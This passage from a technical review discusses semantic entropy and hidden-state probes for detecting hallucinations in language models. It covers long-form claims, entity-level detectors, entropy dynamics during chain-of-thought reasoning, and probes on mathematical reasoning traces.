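For long answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network than for short answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a sentence often has more to do with grammar or wording than with the fact being asked about. A short answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" starts with "Canberra" or "Sydney", but a full sentence probably starts with "The". This explanation fits the results at the last prompt token better than those at the last answer token, because the token after an answer is the end-of-sequence marker whatever the answer's length.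 The middle layers' advantage was probably modest, since the layers chosen for the summary results were still among the last seven of 80.

For Llama-2-70B, the researchers removed training questions whose entropy fell between the 55% and 80% quantiles. If 1,000 questions are sorted from lowest to highest entropy, this drops numbers 551 to 800. A threshold inside that gap leaves 550 low-entropy and 200 high-entropy examples. The filter slightly improved the semantic entropy probes but not the accuracy probes, and it wasn't needed for Llama-3-70B. The researchers filtered only the training data, so the test didn't become easier.

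Semantic entropy probes also beat accuracy probes on new datasets when the models answered in sentences. On the datasets the probes were trained on, accuracy probes often did better for Llama-3-70B, and sampling beat both. Short answers were scored by word overlap and sentences by GPT-4, so the two settings aren't directly comparable. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 75.7% with short answers to 85.0% with sentences, perhaps because GPT-4 accepts wordings that a word-overlap score rejects.

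### Why one score fails for a paragraph

A one-sentence answer to a factual question usually makes one main claim, but a paragraph makes many. Suppose a paragraph contains five independent claims, and the model states each one the same way 90% of the time and gives a single alternative the other 10%. Two samples agree on one claim with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all five with probability 0.82⁵, or 37%. Each claim has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and the entropies of independent claims add up, so the paragraph's semantic entropy is 5 × 0.325, or 1.63 nats. Sampled short answers would have to be split evenly among about five meanings to have the same entropy.

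With 20 such claims, two samples fully agree only 2% of the time. The true entropy is 6.5 nats, but ten samples can't give an estimate above 2.30, so nearly every paragraph of this length scores close to the maximum. The estimate also doesn't show how many claims are bad. If four claims never change and the model invents a different fifth one in every sample, all ten samples differ and the estimate is 2.30, the same as if the model had invented all five.

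Omissions can also separate answers that don't contradict each other. If one biography mentions a birthplace and another leaves it out, the first may entail the second but not the reverse, so the two go into different clusters.

Answer length is already a problem for answers much shorter than a paragraph. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of semantic clusters on SQuAD. Some of this correlation may arise because harder questions get longer answers, but a probe trained on labels from these clusters could still do well by predicting answer length.

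Nguyen and colleagues replace clusters with graded similarity. For n answers, with f(aᵢ, aⱼ) the similarity of two answers and τ a scaling constant, their score is:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

If ten answers all fall into different clusters, their discrete semantic entropy is 2.30, however similar they are. The new score takes similarity into account. With τ = 1 and each answer's similarity to itself equal to 1, the score is −3.21 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9 and −2.54 if every pair has 0.1, and a higher score means more uncertainty. The new score outperformed semantic entropy in question answering, summarisation and translation, but the experiments covered only one-sentence outputs. It still gives one number for the whole text, so it can't show which claim is false.

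### Scoring one claim at a time

Sampling methods handle longer text by splitting it into parts. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, scored each claim in a biography separately. According to *SeSE* (2025), they added the original claim to the newly sampled answers before clustering. *IUQ* (2026) also turns claims into short answers, partly because scores based on token probabilities work less well on longer text. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) splits text further, into single facts, which it represents in a knowledge graph. It performs about as well as leading sampling methods at the sentence level and gives more detail about what is wrong.

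A probe could do the same job by reading the hidden state at the end of each claim and predicting that claim's semantic entropy. Producing the training labels would take a lot of computation. With 18 extra answers per claim, as for the biographies, 1,000 training claims would require 18,000 short answers, plus the work of writing the questions.

Finding the claims at run time is also difficult. Extraction methods usually rewrite claims so that they make sense alone, for example by replacing "He" and "there" in "He moved there in 1931" with a name and a city. The rewritten claim no longer corresponds to a particular stretch of tokens, so it is unclear which hidden state to give the probe.

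### Detecting invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoid this problem by scoring entities, such as names, dates and citations, whose position in the text is clear. They built the detector as follows:

1. Ask a model for detailed answers about research topics, famous people, court cases and scientific literature.
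2. Have Claude 4 Sonnet extract the entities, search the web for each one, and label it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels count as hallucinated.
3. Train a linear probe on the hidden states of every token, at a layer 95% of the way through the network.
4. Score each entity by the highest probability that the probe gives to any of its tokens.

The highest score is useful because often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the final digits. The training objective therefore gradually shifts from labelling every token to producing a high score on at least one token in each false entity and on no tokens in true ones.

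The researchers also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. These can change the model's answers, so this version isn't a linear probe in the usual sense. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Sampled semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 8B | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
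| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 8B | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 8B | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 8B | 0.714 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

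At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, the linear probe detects 65% of the 70B model's hallucinated entities and semantic entropy detects 39%. The TriviaQA scores look high partly because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

#### What the comparison with semantic entropy means

For the long-answer rows, Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy by cutting the text just before an entity, sampling ten short continuations and clustering them. This is easier to automate than writing questions about claims, but it measures something different. "She joined the laboratory in" could continue with "1998" or "Geneva", and both could be true, so the entropy can be high without any factual disagreement. Once a response has given an invented date, later continuations may repeat it, which makes the entropy low even though the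 date is false.

The adapted score depends only on the text before the entity, so it would be the same whichever name the model then wrote, whereas the probe uses the tokens of the name itself. The gap of 0.15 between the two on LongFact therefore combines a difference in labels with a difference in the text each method uses, and it can't show how much better factual labels are than entropy labels. Training a probe on the entropy scores would separate the two differences, but Obeso and colleagues did not do this.

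Some of their other findings suggest that the factual probes detect more than the model's own uncertainty. LoRA probes worked nearly as well on other models' text as on their own model's, with AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04. Semantic entropy measures the uncertainty of the model that produced the answer, so a probe that detects this uncertainty should transfer this well only if different models tend to be unsure of the same facts.

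Linear probes trained on short answers did not transfer well to long ones. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on LongFact, regardless of the number of training examples, while probes trained on LongFact lost less than 0.05 on TriviaQA. Existing semantic entropy probes were trained mostly on short questions, so they may well have the same weakness, although these results are for probes trained on factual labels rather than semantic entropy.

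#### How reliable the detector is

The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 mistakes in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of these and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The method can also miss false relationships between real things, such as a claim that a real scientist belonged to the wrong academy, because neither name is invented.

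Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and stopped it when a LoRA probe's score for any token passed 0.5. Without the probe, the model gave about 21 right and 55 wrong answers out of 100 questions and declined the rest. With the probe, it gave about ten right answers and nine wrong ones. The probe prevented most of the errors but also blocked more than half of the correct answers.

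An earlier paper, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* by CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, trained span-level probes on three tasks that require a model to stick to supplied material. The probes did well on the task they were trained on but poorly on the others, and those trained on hand-inserted mistakes did poorly on natural ones. By contrast, Obeso and colleagues' probe worked on medical answers it had not been trained on, perhaps because its training data covered far more topics.

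*Simple Factuality Probes* (2025) tests probes on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Like those of Obeso and colleagues, these probes are trained on factual labels. The results therefore strengthen the case for reading hidden states in large models, but they don't show that entropy labels would work as well.

### Before the model has worked out the answer

In long reasoning, the model may write thousands of tokens, but the result is often a single number, which is easy to compare between samples. For the mathematics problems in the table, Obeso and colleagues extracted the final answer from each of ten solutions and clustered only those answers. Sampled semantic entropy reached 0.852 for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above the linear probe. Clustering final answers instead of whole solutions could explain much of the gap between this result and OpenHalDet's near-chance score on mathematics.

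A probe may have more difficulty predicting the entropy of the final answers before the reasoning starts. For short answers, the probabilities of the first token already help predict it, but a reasoning model often begins with a stock phrase such as "Let me", whose probability is nearly the same for every problem. The distribution of final answers may depend on a calculation that takes hundreds of steps, and a single forward pass may not contain enough computation to predict the outcome.

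The hidden state can still carry information about how hard the problem is. On the logic puzzles Kirin used, surface features combined with the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.709, which rose to 0.758 when the first 48 tokens of reasoning were included. About four fifths of the above-chance AUROC was therefore available before the model wrote anything.

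#### Two kinds of spread

Once a model has begun reasoning, "semantic entropy" can mean the spread of final answers either over fresh attempts at the problem or over different continuations of the same partial attempt. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates the second by sampling several continuations from one point in the reasoning and computing the entropy of their final answers.

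Suppose ten fresh attempts give 42 six times, 24 three times and 12 once. The entropy across fresh attempts is then 0.90 nats. If one attempt has just concluded that the answer is 24, nearly all its continuations will also end with 24, so the entropy across those continuations is close to zero. A probe trained on the first entropy could indicate that other attempts would disagree, while a probe trained on the second would indicate only that this attempt had settled on an answer.

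In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tracked how reasoning models settle on an answer. They interrupted three models at regular intervals, added a prompt that forced an answer, and averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over the answer's tokens. On 100 problems from mathematics, science, coding and logic, the entropy stayed high and then fell sharply, 30% to 34% of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. In the model they plotted in detail, accuracy was below 20% before the fall and above 60% after it.

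This token entropy takes less compute than sampling continuations, but it counts "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers. The averaged curve also exaggerates how abrupt the change is, because Xu and colleagues lined up the attempts at their sharpest fall before averaging them. Accuracy is only somewhat above 60%, so many settled answers are wrong. Consistent errors can therefore also go unnoticed when entropy is low late in the reasoning.

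They use the fall to decide when to stop reasoning. Each new entropy value gets a score Zᵢ, the logarithm of how much more likely that value is after the fall than before it. The running total is:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

If four checks score −1, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5, the totals after each check are 0, 0.5, 1.7 and 3.2. With a threshold of 3, the model stops at the fourth check. This method saved 11.1% of the tokens with an average accuracy of 63.06%, about three to four percentage points higher than two earlier stopping methods. A developer who only wants to know whether an attempt has settled may therefore not need a trained probe.

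*ERR+* (2026) reports a related pattern in which the entropy of the reasoning tokens falls more sharply in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. Token entropy is further from semantic entropy, since it can be high when there are many ways to phrase the next step, even if they all lead to the same result.

### Probes on reasoning traces

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can detect wrong answers in long mathematical reasoning by the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. The main probe was a small transformer rather than a linear classifier, and it was trained on whether the final answer was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

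A classifier achieved much of that performance without hidden states. It used only eleven features of the text, including how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, and scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that the probe should beat this baseline by at least 0.05, and it fell short for both models. Researchers who claim that a probe reads a reasoning model's uncertainty should compare it with a baseline like this, because hesitation and backtracking are often visible in the text.

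The probe also missed some kinds of failure much more often than others. To distinguish them, the researchers sampled continuations from many points in each wrong attempt and measured how many reached the right answer. In a "near miss", success remained possible throughout. In a second group, success was possible at first but became very unlikely after a particular step. In a third, the problem was out of reach from the start. With a cutoff of 0.5 for the larger model, the probe missed 47% of the near misses, 81% of the second group, and a similar share of the third.

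Semantic entropy over continuations might have the same weakness. Near misses have some correct and some incorrect continuations, so their answers vary. After an unrecoverable mistake, the continuations may all repeat the same wrong answer, giving an entropy near zero. But they could also reach different wrong answers, which would raise the entropy and reveal the mistake. Finding out which happens would require clustering the existing continuations.

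Subhnil and colleagues reversed the pattern by training a second probe on the same hidden states, using the success rates of continuations from wrong attempts as labels. The original probe gave an unrecoverable attempt a higher confidence score than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the change.

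Finding the step where an attempt went wrong was harder still. A rule that guessed a late step based on the length of the reasoning did at least as well as every individual probe. For the smaller model, a probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some relevant information. Noisy labels may have obscured more of it, since the step labeled as the error was determined from only 4 to 16 continuations per point.

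In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused a reasoning model, had it write a question about its partial solution, and trained a probe on the hidden states before and after the question. The probe predicted the share of continuations that would end correctly. Its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.157 for a 1.7B model and 0.121 for a 14B model.

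Those scores are hard to judge without a baseline. If 85% of individual outcomes are correct, predicting 0.85 every time gives a Brier score of 0.128, so the probe's score can improve simply because the model is more accurate, even if the probe learns nothing new. Luo and colleagues also found that acting on the probe's warnings corrected wrong attempts no more often than it made right ones wrong.

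#### Using entropy labels

All these trace probes were trained on correct answers or success rates. Entropy labels would not need an answer key, but they would require sampling several full solutions to each training problem and clustering the final answers. Dong and colleagues' predictor for speculative decoding comes close, but it estimates how likely the model is to express a given next step, not how much the final answers will vary.

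Agents add the problem of deciding which outcomes count as the same. Two runs may edit different files and both fix a bug, or make identical edits after reading different sources. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* applies entropy labels to agents more narrowly, just after a web search. For code, it is more natural to group programs by behaviour, as *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* does, than to compare their text.

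Labels for long reasoning also take far more computation than labels for trivia. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B wrote an average of 4,611 tokens per competition mathematics problem when it reasoned at length. Ten solutions to each of 2,000 problems would take about 92 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for five-token answers. The computation needed for sampling at run time grows by the same factor, so the break-even point stays the same.
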